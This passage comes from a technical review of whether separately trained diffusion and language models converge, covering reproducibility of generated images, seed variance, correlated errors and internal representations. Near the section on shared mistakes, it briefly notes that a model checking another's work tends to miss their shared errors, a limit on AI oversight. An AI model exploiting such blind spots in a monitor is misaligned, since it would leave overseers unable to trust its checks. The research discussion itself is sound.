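With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training faces, so the two networks generated different people from the same noise. With 1,000 images, the pictures still resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set. At that size, each network removed noise equally well from new photographs and from those it had trained on.

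Together, the two sets of experiments show this pattern:

| Number of training images | Both models train on the same images | The models train on separate images |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Similar pictures, copied from the shared set | Different pictures, each copied from one set |
| Intermediate | Less agreement | Distorted versions of training images |
| Many | Similar new pictures | Similar new pictures |

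The match between the pictures depends on how they are drawn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a sampler (the procedure that turns noise into a picture) that injects fresh noise at every step, and they gave both networks the same starting noise and the same injected noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested the effects of the two kinds of noise separately, using the original networks. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for images with identical patterns of pixel values and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the same injected noise, the average similarity was 0.93 when the starting noise also matched and 0.89 when it did not. With different injected noise, it was 0.02.

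The starting noise matters little here because each step replaces some of the old noise with new noise, and hardly any of the original is left when the face takes shape. The networks still have to turn the added noise into a face in the same way, so the result is still evidence that they agree. But one starting noise leads to one picture only with deterministic samplers, like those that Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used.

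The number of images needed for agreement is also uncertain. Emmerling and colleagues trained two more U-Nets, each on a separate set of only 500 butterfly photographs, and found that they also drew similar pictures from the same injected noise. These networks trained for 50 passes through the data, which may have been too few to memorise it, and they were poor at removing heavy noise. The figure of 100,000 therefore comes from one experiment with small face images and is not a general threshold.

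### Where the learned functions differ

Two denoisers can produce similar pictures even if they disagree at low noise levels. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with separate sets of 100,000 faces and got the same result. They then added noise to 200 photographs and compared the directions in which the two denoisers moved each image. At a noise level of 1.0 the directions were very similar, but at 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55.

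The most likely reason is that at low noise levels there is very little to correct. The right correction is about as large as the noise, so once the noise is smaller than a network's usual error, the direction the network gives is mostly error. Pavlova and Wei found that below a noise level of about 0.05, their network moved images further from the clean originals. Disagreements this small hardly change how a finished picture looks. They matter more to someone using the score itself, because calculating it means dividing by σ², which multiplies an error in the denoiser by a million at a noise level of 0.001.

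U-Nets and transformers differ more when they fill in missing parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues masked a square in the middle of each picture and used diffusion models to complete it. Models of the same type still agreed with each other, but agreement between U-Nets and transformers fell by an amount that depended on the picture. Scores between the two types stayed above 0.5 for one picture and fell below 0.3 for another.

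Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The completion method uses the denoiser's slope (how its output changes with its input), and two functions can have nearly the same values but different slopes. The method also gives the networks inputs unlike the noisy photographs they trained on. The training objective doesn't determine a best answer for those inputs, so the task is no longer well-posed.

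### The training loss favours copying

The argument that began with the ideal denoiser assumed that networks learn from the full distribution of photographs. In practice they have a finite training set, and the denoiser that fits a finite set best is also unique. It predicts a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

D(y, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Training images closer to y get more weight. If the training set consists of two one-pixel images, with brightness −1 and 1, the formula becomes D(y, σ) = tanh(y/σ²). The path ends at 1 if the starting noise is positive, at −1 if it is negative, and somewhere else only if it is exactly 0. Likewise, the ideal denoiser for a training set of photographs can only reproduce those photographs.

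The argument from a unique minimiser explains the memorisation regime very well. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on few images reached the minimum training loss and produced nearly the same pictures as the formula gives. However, the argument predicts that the networks will copy their training images.

A diffusion model at the minimum of its training loss would only reproduce its training images, so networks that draw new pictures have not reached that minimum. They could miss it in many different ways, so their agreement needs another explanation. They may all have come close to the denoiser for the full distribution that the training images were drawn from, or they may share an inductive bias that makes them miss the minimum in the same way.

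### What the networks add to the data

Kamb and Ganguli, in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, give the most detailed account of such a bias. Convolutional networks estimate the noise at each pixel mainly from nearby pixels, and they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It resembles the copying formula, except that it calculates the weights separately for each pixel, by comparing the surrounding patch with patches from anywhere in the training images. One pixel might therefore move towards one photograph while a distant pixel moves towards another, and the result is a new image made of pieces that fit together locally.

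Their formula predicts individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in a U-Net's output, while the copying formula accounted for 41%. The formula contains no random starting weights, and its only adjustable setting is the patch size at each noise level. If it can predict what a network will draw from a particular noise image, the training seed can have had little influence on the picture. The prediction was less accurate, at 77%, for a small network with attention, which isn't limited to nearby pixels.

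Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for a bias by a different route. Near any given noisy image, their denoiser works like a set of volume controls. It splits the image into patterns, keeps those that probably belong to the picture, and turns down those that are probably noise. In symbols,

f(y) = Σ λₖ(y) ⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩ eₖ(y),

where the eₖ are the patterns, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of each in the image, and λₖ is the setting of its control, usually between 0 and 1. Both the patterns and the settings depend on the image. In trained networks, the patterns were ripples that ran along the edges of objects and across smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

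To find out whether the ripples came from the photographs or the networks, the researchers trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would work better. The networks learned most of the right patterns but also kept some ripples that they should have removed. Those ripples did not suit the images, so they must have come from the architecture or the training procedure. For another class of artificial images, with smooth regions and smooth edges, ripples are close to the best choice, and the networks performed nearly optimally.

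It is less clear that this bias explains why different architectures agree. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) point out that the harmonic bases still have no precise definition, and cite evidence that the account may not extend to transformers. They also found that each architecture learns some directions of variation more easily than others. In one common U-Net, the default way of resizing images inside the network produced a lopsided bias. Biases specific to one design can help explain why two U-Nets agree, but not why a U-Net agrees with a transformer.

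### How far averages and variances go

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler source of agreement that doesn't depend on the architecture. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 face images, each 32 pixels wide. All four networks drew similar pictures from the same noise, and pictures from different networks were closer to each other than to the nearest training photograph.

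They then replaced the networks with the bell-curve formula, extended to all directions at once. The formula uses only the average image and the covariance, a table of how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. It gave almost identical pictures for the two sets of faces, and these looked much like the networks' pictures. This makes sense because a picture's broad layout forms at high noise levels, where the formula approximates the ideal denoiser well. At 64 pixels, the formula's pictures looked worse than the networks', especially around edges.

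To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues ranked the faces along the second-largest direction of variation, instead of dividing them at random, and trained models on the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, with 3,000 faces in each group. Another group combined faces from the top and bottom, which changed the variance along that direction. Models trained on these groups agreed less than models trained on random groups of the same size, and the models trained on the top and bottom groups differed most.

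The experiment shows that agreement depends on the data having similar statistics, but it can't show that means and covariances are the statistics that matter. Faces from the top and bottom of the ranking probably differ in other ways too, so models that learned the full distribution of each group would also disagree. A sharper test would keep the means and covariances the same and change everything else.

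Zhang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories of object, and found striking similarities between the pictures the models generated from the same noise. When they gave one model the same noise but asked for different classes of object, the pictures often shared features such as colour. The distributions differ in these cases, so the resemblance can't come from a common true distribution, but it could come from simple statistics that the distributions share.

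Wang and colleagues' theory also describes an error that separately trained models have in common. With a limited training set, the bell-curve denoiser behaves on average as if the noise were stronger than it is. If every direction has variance λ, the effective noise variance κ satisfies

κ = σ² + (d/n) · κλ/(κ + λ),

where d is the number of pixel values in an image and n is the number of training images. With λ = 4 and σ² = 1, the ideal denoiser keeps 80% of a deviation from the average image. If there are only as many images as pixel values, κ is 2.56, and the denoiser keeps just 61%. With ten times as many images, it keeps 79%.

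The trained networks showed the same effect. Those trained on 3,000 faces drew smooth faces that leaned towards the average, and with about 30,000 this tendency disappeared. Two models can therefore resemble each other partly because both are wrong in the same direction. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also distinguish between models agreeing and models being right. They define generalisation as the absence of variation between models, which doesn't guarantee that the models are correct.

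The bell-curve account is weakest on the details. It predicted how much two U-Nets' pictures would differ for each starting noise, but the correlation with the actual differences was only 0.33. The actual differences were also much larger than predicted. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinear effects that the formula leaves out.

There is some direct evidence that diffusion models can learn a true distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained one on artificial data with a known score, and its error shrank as they added data. They also trained a model on 50,000 images generated by another diffusion model, and the two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80. However, both had the same architecture, so the second was learning images that a network with its architecture could certainly produce.

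The explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that each explains a different part of the similarity. Shared averages and covariances explain much of the layout and colour, even across architectures. Biases such as locality explain how networks fill in detail without copying their training images. More data brings the networks closer to the true distribution, but researchers can't measure how close because nobody knows the true score for photographs.

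### Large text-to-image models and Betker's claim

There is much less evidence for large models. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on billions of captioned images. They gave each version the same 1,000 noise images and the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 produced similar images from 63% of the noise images, but no two of versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 did so from more than 21%. When the prompt was the same but the noise was different, almost none of the images were similar.

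The developers continued training version 1.1 to make version 1.2, and then continued from version 1.2 to make both 1.3 and 1.4, so these were not separate training runs. Models with a common ancestor should score higher, so scores below 21% count against the idea that large models converge. However, the versions were trained on different subsets of the data, and a single prompt is a small sample. *The Journey, Not the Destination* also reports that Stable Diffusion versions draw more similar pictures from the same noise than from different noise, but those versions share ancestry too.

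James Betker's 2023 post claimed that convolutional diffusion models, transformers and autoregressive generators all end up producing the same images. The CIFAR-10 results support this claim for convolutional networks and transformers, at least for small pictures. None of the experiments described here tests it for autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece and choose each piece at random according to a list of probabilities.

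It is hard to say what such a test would compare because, as Wang and colleagues note, an autoregressive model makes a chain of random choices and has no starting noise to share with a diffusion model. If both kinds of model learned the same distribution perfectly, each picture would be equally likely to come from either, but we would have no reason to expect the same random numbers to give the same picture in both. Betker's claim makes most sense as a statement about the range of images the models produce, which reproducibility scores don't measure.

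### The same function, computed in unknown ways

All these experiments compare what the networks draw or how they remove noise, so they concern only the input-output function, the coarsest of the four levels of sameness. Even the ripples that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found are properties of that function, since they describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. None of the studies compares the hidden layers, circuits or weights of separately trained diffusion models.

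Kamb and Ganguli's results show that very different computations can produce similar pictures. U-Nets and transformers have different components, and their formula has no hidden layers. The formula compares each patch of the noisy image with every patch in the training set. A network can't do this because it no longer has the training images when it generates a picture.

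## Do separately trained language models end up with the same capabilities?

Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, so two models that reached its minimum would agree on the probability of every possible next token. Real models only get close to that minimum. Separately trained models often get similar average scores, but they disagree on many individual questions, and some abilities appear in one run but not another.

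### Fifty runs of one design

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the seed alone by extending Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They trained nine new versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which made ten seeds per size including the originals. All fifty models trained on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed changed their starting weights and how the text was shuffled and packed.

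Models of the same size trained from different seeds generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. But on four of the eight tests, even the largest models did no better than guessing, so their similar scores on those four show only that none of them had learned to do the tests.

On the other four tests, the researchers counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two runs were outliers, both with 410 million weights. In both, the loss spiked during training and accuracy suddenly dropped. Statistics of their weights had started to drift away from those of the other eight runs long before that. Because the standard deviation comes from the same ten runs, this test identifies runs that differ from the rest but doesn't show that the rest have similar accuracy.

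Individual answers varied much more than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 when two models agree no more often than chance would produce. On two tests of science questions, κ between seeds ended at about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

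Two such runs can have exactly the same score without computing the same function. Suppose each gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Both might be right on 485 questions, and each might be right on another 115 that the other gets wrong. Both would then be wrong on the remaining 285, and might choose the same wrong answer on 140 of those. In that case they would give the same answer on 625 questions, but on 230 questions only one of them would be right.

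Agreement between the runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong default answers at that stage.

### Closer to the text, further from each other

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full probabilities instead of only their chosen answers. They took five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size, ran them on text containing 4,662 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence between pairs of seeds. The average went through four phases:

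| Training steps | Difference between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Match how common each token is, ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to depend on context, in a different way in each run |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models | Make better use of earlier text |

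The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs moved closer to the true probabilities even as they moved further from each other. For example, suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and two forecasters both say 50%. Later one says 60% and the other 80%. Each forecast's KL divergence from the truth has fallen, from 0.082 to 0.022 and 0.028 respectively, but the divergence between the two has risen from zero to 0.105. As shown earlier, two runs must agree as their losses approach the minimum, but they can still move apart on the way there.

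In the fourth phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. This supports the capacity hypothesis for outputs, at least up to 410 million weights, even though the five seeds at the largest size included one of the two outlier runs.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that convergence depends on the word. Runs agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they started. In the sentence "She is interested in astronomy", almost any competent model will expect "in" after "interested", but thousands of nouns could follow "in". There is a single true distribution in both cases, but a model needs far more examples to estimate thousands of small probabilities. Mistakes about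 a rare word, like errors on rare inputs, also add little to the average loss.

### How much benchmark scores move

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that larger models' scores varied noticeably with the seed. Allen-Zhu trained eight copies of a transformer with about 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 on a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on most other standard tests. On two tests that involve finding information in a document, they varied by 8 and 9 points. The variation remained substantial when he kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting weights. Perplexity, a measure based on the average loss, was fairly stable.

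This is compatible with the consistency of the Pythia runs. The highest and lowest of eight draws from a bell curve are typically about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. A chart of averages would make such runs look similar. But a researcher who compares two designs by training each of them once could still easily mistake a 2-point difference due to luck for a real improvement.

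Some of this variation may not reflect any difference in ability. If 300 questions on a 1,000-question test were toss-ups for a particular design, each run would get a different set of about 150 right, and the highest and lowest scores among eight runs would typically differ by 2.5 points. If all 1,000 questions were toss-ups, the gap would be about 4.5 points. Swings of 8 or 9 points are therefore too large to explain this way, unless the test is much shorter. They suggest that some runs became better than others at retrieving information.

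### Abilities that only some runs acquire

For some abilities, training runs split into two groups instead of clustering around an average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, each with a different random seed. None of the smallest networks could handle the longer numbers. Above a minimum size, some networks did well and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded grew with network size.

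This pattern can make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. If a researcher trains only one model per size, the scores may jump because the next model happened to fall in the successful group. Zhao and colleagues still saw the two groups when they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure based on the loss.

Their experiment with English questions tested whether networks learned the correct rule or a cruder one. To turn "The unicorn that can sing does dance" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Does the unicorn that can sing dance?" The cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Can the unicorn that sing does dance?" The questions in the training set fitted both rules, but its other sentences favoured one rule or the other to varying degrees. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule,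 three-layer networks scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Each of the larger networks applied one rule more consistently, almost perfectly, but the seed determined which rule, so they agreed with one another less than the smaller networks did. This qualifies the capacity hypothesis, since a larger network may be able to follow any of several rules more exactly. It doesn't refute the argument about well-posed tasks, because the examples never established which rule was right. Similarly, an addition network can be perfect on every length it trained on and still fail at 40 digits.

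Zhao and colleagues also looked for this split in a pretrained model. Training dozens of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, randomised its final attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it. They did this 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The models' training losses did not split into two groups. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time.

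These 80 models shared almost all their starting weights, so they were not trained fully separately. But they show that a random change to a small part of a network can determine whether it learns a skill, and that the average loss may not reflect this.

For other skills, the seed mainly affects when the model learns them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Pythia models could continue a sequence that counted up to 9 and then began again. Some of the smaller models never learned to. At 160 million and 410 million weights, the models from all ten seeds did, but at widely different points in training. Someone who tested those models halfway through training could have concluded that they had different abilities, when some had just not learned the skill yet. The result comes from a single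 prompt, although Baherwani and colleagues saw similar patterns on three other tasks.

### Does a head start wear off?

If separately trained models converged on the same solution, the effect of their starting weights should eventually disappear. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in their weights at the start of ordinary training. One model in each pair started from random weights, while the other had first spent 500 steps learning to predict sequences of interleaved brackets.

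The short warm-up raised the average score on ten tests by about 1.2 points, across twelve combinations of model size and training text. A warm-up on ordinary text had little effect, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the benefit. At a model size of 3 billion weights, the advantage lasted through 100 billion tokens of training.

Most of these results come from single runs, and differences of about a point are within the range Allen-Zhu found between seeds on individual tests. Averaging over ten tests and twelve pairs makes luck a less likely explanation. Still, the two models in a pair may have been on the same path. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of training at the 3-billion size, as one would expect if it moved the model further along that path. A longer experiment might show the model without the warm-up catching up.

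### The same data, a different design

The best evidence from language models for James Betker's claim that architecture affects only the efficiency of training comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They asked how a model's loss on general text is related to its loss on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For more than 6,000 snapshots of models during and after training, the relation closely followed

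L(test) ≈ K · (L(text) − E(text))^γ + E(test),

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that the type of model could reach, and K and γ are constants fitted to the data.

They then changed one part of the training setup at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the training text moved it substantially. Changing the model's size, the optimiser or the length of text it could process had little or no effect. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba also made very little difference, even though Mamba compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, while a transformer can access every earlier token.

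If a Llama and a Mamba model train on the same data and reach the same loss on general text, they should also have nearly the same average loss on the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether the two designs have similar inductive biases or converge to similar solutions, and leave the question open. Their curve relates average losses, so two models at the same point on it could still succeed on different questions. A model can also fit the curve without having the ability being tested. On one set of science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, but its loss still followed the curve.

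These averages can hide differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu trained transformers and several designs with a fixed-size state, including the newer Mamba2, on the same data. The transformers were better at recalling a birth year from a passage, even when the passage had no more than 500 tokens. The nine tests used by Mayilvahanan and colleagues consist mainly of short questions, which require little of this kind of recall. Allen-Zhu also did not match his models by loss, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. Together, the two studies suggest that the data largely determines how average performance improves as the loss falls, but that architecture still affects particular abilities.

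### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies differ in training data, design and random seed. Two good models will agree on many questions just because both are right, so researchers look at the questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and two models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they will match a third of the time.

Language models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models. On the second leaderboard, two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the two have no publicly stated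 connection.

That last figure is too high to be good evidence of convergence. It seems more likely that the models share a hidden common origin. Separate runs of the same Pythia design, trained on the same text, reached a κ of only about 0.5. Those models were much smaller and took different tests, so the comparison is rough, but a near-perfect match between independently trained models would still be surprising.

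Models also often choose the same wrong answer on questions that none of them gets right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, which implies an average of about 61%. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case models that agree on the correct answer would appear to share a mistake.

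The same problem complicates the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. As two models improve, they miss fewer ordinary questions, so a larger share of the questions they both still miss will have a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key. Their errors could therefore become more similar even if the models themselves did not.

Shared errors limit how much users gain from consulting several models. On the Colombian legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each only 70% accurate would have been right 95% of the time.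 A model that checks another's work will also tend to miss the errors they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this concern in its title.

### The same joke

Models can also give the same answer when a question has no single correct answer. In the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, the writer asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a funny joke. All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they "make up everything". Asked for a fact about the ocean, all three said that it produces about half or more of the world's oxygen. But when the writer asked each model for five more jokes, only one joke appeared on more than one list, and suggestions for a dish to cook varied more.

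Learning the same probabilities would not be enough to produce this result. Suppose the atom joke makes up 3% of replies to such a request in ordinary text. If three models learned this perfectly and sampled their replies from those probabilities, all three would tell the joke on the same attempt less than once in 30,000 attempts. For all three to tell it regularly, something must also have concentrated their probabilities on a few replies. Later training, in which developers reward answers that people like, could do this.

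*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued more broadly that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the responses with several methods, none of which supported the two-cluster description. They also objected that the original study had used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that much of the reported similarity came from answering the same prompt, but that some remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied,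 but they did not settle whether the hivemind is real.

### Explaining the resemblance between developers

Convergence on a correct answer is only one of several reasons why models from different companies might behave alike. Each explanation predicts that a different change would make them less similar:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce the similarity |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Train the models on separate collections of text |
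| Training on one another's outputs | Remove text written by other models |
| Copied methods | Keep the data the same and vary the architecture or the way people rate answers |
| Shared benchmark targets | Test the models on new, unpublished questions |
| Convergence on a correct answer | None of these, provided that the data still supports the answer |

There is some evidence for several of these explanations. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that overlapping data matters a great deal for average performance. One commenter on the forum post points out that chatbots from other companies sometimes describe themselves as trained by OpenAI. They could have picked this up directly from OpenAI's models or from conversations people published online. Another possibility raised in the replies is that people who rate answers tend to like the same safe jokes. That would count as a copied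 method, and it could make models similar even if none had trained on another's output.

Models may also score similarly because their developers aim at the same benchmarks. This explains similar mistakes less well, since a developer has no reason to train a model towards a particular wrong answer. Models can still share errors on popular benchmarks if their training data includes the same faulty solutions. Such solutions are less likely to explain shared errors on a specialised subject such as Colombian law, though models could have learned the same misconception from the same legal websites.

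Wrong answers are more useful than right ones for telling these explanations apart, as long as researchers check the answer key first. Researchers could also give the questions to people. If people and models favour the same wrong option, the wording of the question may be enough to explain the models' agreement, but a common source becomes more likely if the models agree on an option that few people choose. Models trained the same way from different random seeds would provide a useful baseline, because two companies' models should not normally agree more closely than these do.

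The most direct test would be to train two language models from scratch on separate collections of text, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did with photographs of faces, and then compare their answers. If neither collection contained text written by other models, any agreement could not come from shared documents or from copying other models. To rule out copied methods as well, the two models would need different architectures and different ways of learning from human feedback.

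## Do language models that behave alike work alike inside?

Two language models can reach the same answer by different steps. Comparing their answers won't reveal the difference, so researchers have compared the models' internal workings, from single components to the mechanisms behind particular skills. Separately trained models often hold similar information, but the parts that process it vary from run to run.

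### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. The weights for a prompt form a grid with a row and a column for each token. Because the rows and columns stand for tokens instead of neurons, researchers can directly compare the grids of two separately trained models.

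Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared these grids across 26 training setups for small GPT-style models. The models had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers and up to 124 million weights, and half of the setups used a different optimiser. They trained 1,210 models in total, using five seeds for each of the two largest setups and 50 for each of the others.

To score a head, they ran 100 prompts through two models and calculated the cosine similarity between that head's grids and those of every head in the same layer of the other model. They took the highest similarity and averaged it over all the other seeds. A head scores 1 if every other run has a head with identical grids.

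In an 8-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Deeper models had bigger dips. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The first token in a prompt can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern there. Two heads that always put their whole weight on one token, and on different tokens wherever possible, would still score 0.2 on a five-token prompt but only 0.02 on a fifty-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of that fall could come from the first token making up a smaller share of the prompt.

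Several heads can also share the same best match, which raises the scores of layers whose heads are nearly interchangeable. Heads in the middle layers were the least like their neighbours, so they had fewer plausible matches in another run. The dip in the middle layers may partly reflect how specialised their heads are.

Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, while hardly changing their perplexity. Layers with larger query weights, which determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. Weight decay may therefore help by limiting the growth of these weights, much as it narrowed the solutions in the y = 6x example.

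The unstable heads do contribute to the model's predictions. When the researchers deleted heads one at a time, the less stable ones in later layers tended to matter more than their neighbours, although the correlations were small and noisy.

The heads add their outputs to a shared running total called the residual stream. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar between seeds than the heads were. However, they scored the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the size of the gap means little. CKA also ignores rotations, which may be the main way residual streams differ.

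### The same activity, rotated?

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher McCann (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers differ internally by little more than a random rotation of the residual stream's coordinates. Such a rotation is one of the symmetries that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged.

McCann first analyzed a two-layer transformer of 104,448 weights. It read sequences of brackets and reported each bracket's type, how many were still open, and whether the sequence was valid so far. He then repeated much of the analysis on nine seeds of the 70-million-weight Pythia model.

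His main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to break a model's activity into interpretable features. It approximates the activity x as

x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than coordinates, but only a few are active at once. The encoder calculates the strengths, and the decoder contains the directions.

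If two models represent information in the same coordinates, an autoencoder trained on one should also work on the other. McCann measured this with explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. From the third of Pythia's six layers onwards, the transferred autoencoder scored below zero on average. He then found the rotation that best lined up the two models' activity on one batch of text, and applying it raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

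The fitted rotations looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the squared distance from making no change at all is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia's 512 coordinates. McCann measured an average of 31.99. Shifting every coordinate by one place would give the same distance, but he also showed that the rotations were not close to any reordering of the coordinates.

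We would expect a random orientation if training has no preferred axes and starts from random weights. The test of convergence is how well two runs match after the rotation, and the reconstruction scores exaggerate this match. In the two-layer network, McCann's autoencoder scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on rotated activity from another seed, but it also scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity. A high score therefore mainly shows that the rotation has aligned the broad directions of variation.

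A better test is whether a given feature becomes active on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Even in the best layer, though, only about half the features had a correlation above 0.5, so many still behave differently in the two models.

Rotation is a problem for any tool that reads weights. If a layer in one model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the equivalent layer in a rotated model multiplies Rx by WRᵀ. The two layers produce the same output, but the entries of their matrices may look unrelated. Comparing the matrices number by number would therefore suggest two different mechanisms. A feature's direction in the first model would also be the wrong direction to look for in the second.

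The same applies to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia seed, then added them unrotated to other seeds. They changed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. He describes the effect as inverted, but he measured it with the KL divergence, which measures how much predictions change but not in which direction. The failure of unrotated vectors also does not establish that rotated ones would work.

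Rotation doesn't make the weights match either. McCann compared two-layer networks that had the same input and output weights, and searched for the rotation, neuron order and other symmetries that best aligned them. The mean squared difference in the worst-matching weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 he had set. He also used the effect of deleting each component in one network to predict the effect of deleting its counterpart in another. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks' outputs were nearly identical.

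A pure rotation would leave every attention pattern unchanged, because the weights that produce the pattern would rotate with the activity. So rotation alone can't explain the unstable heads that Bali and colleagues found.

### Two autoencoders, one model

Sparse autoencoders also have their own random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of these seeds by training several autoencoders on the same finished model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the autoencoders' starting weights.

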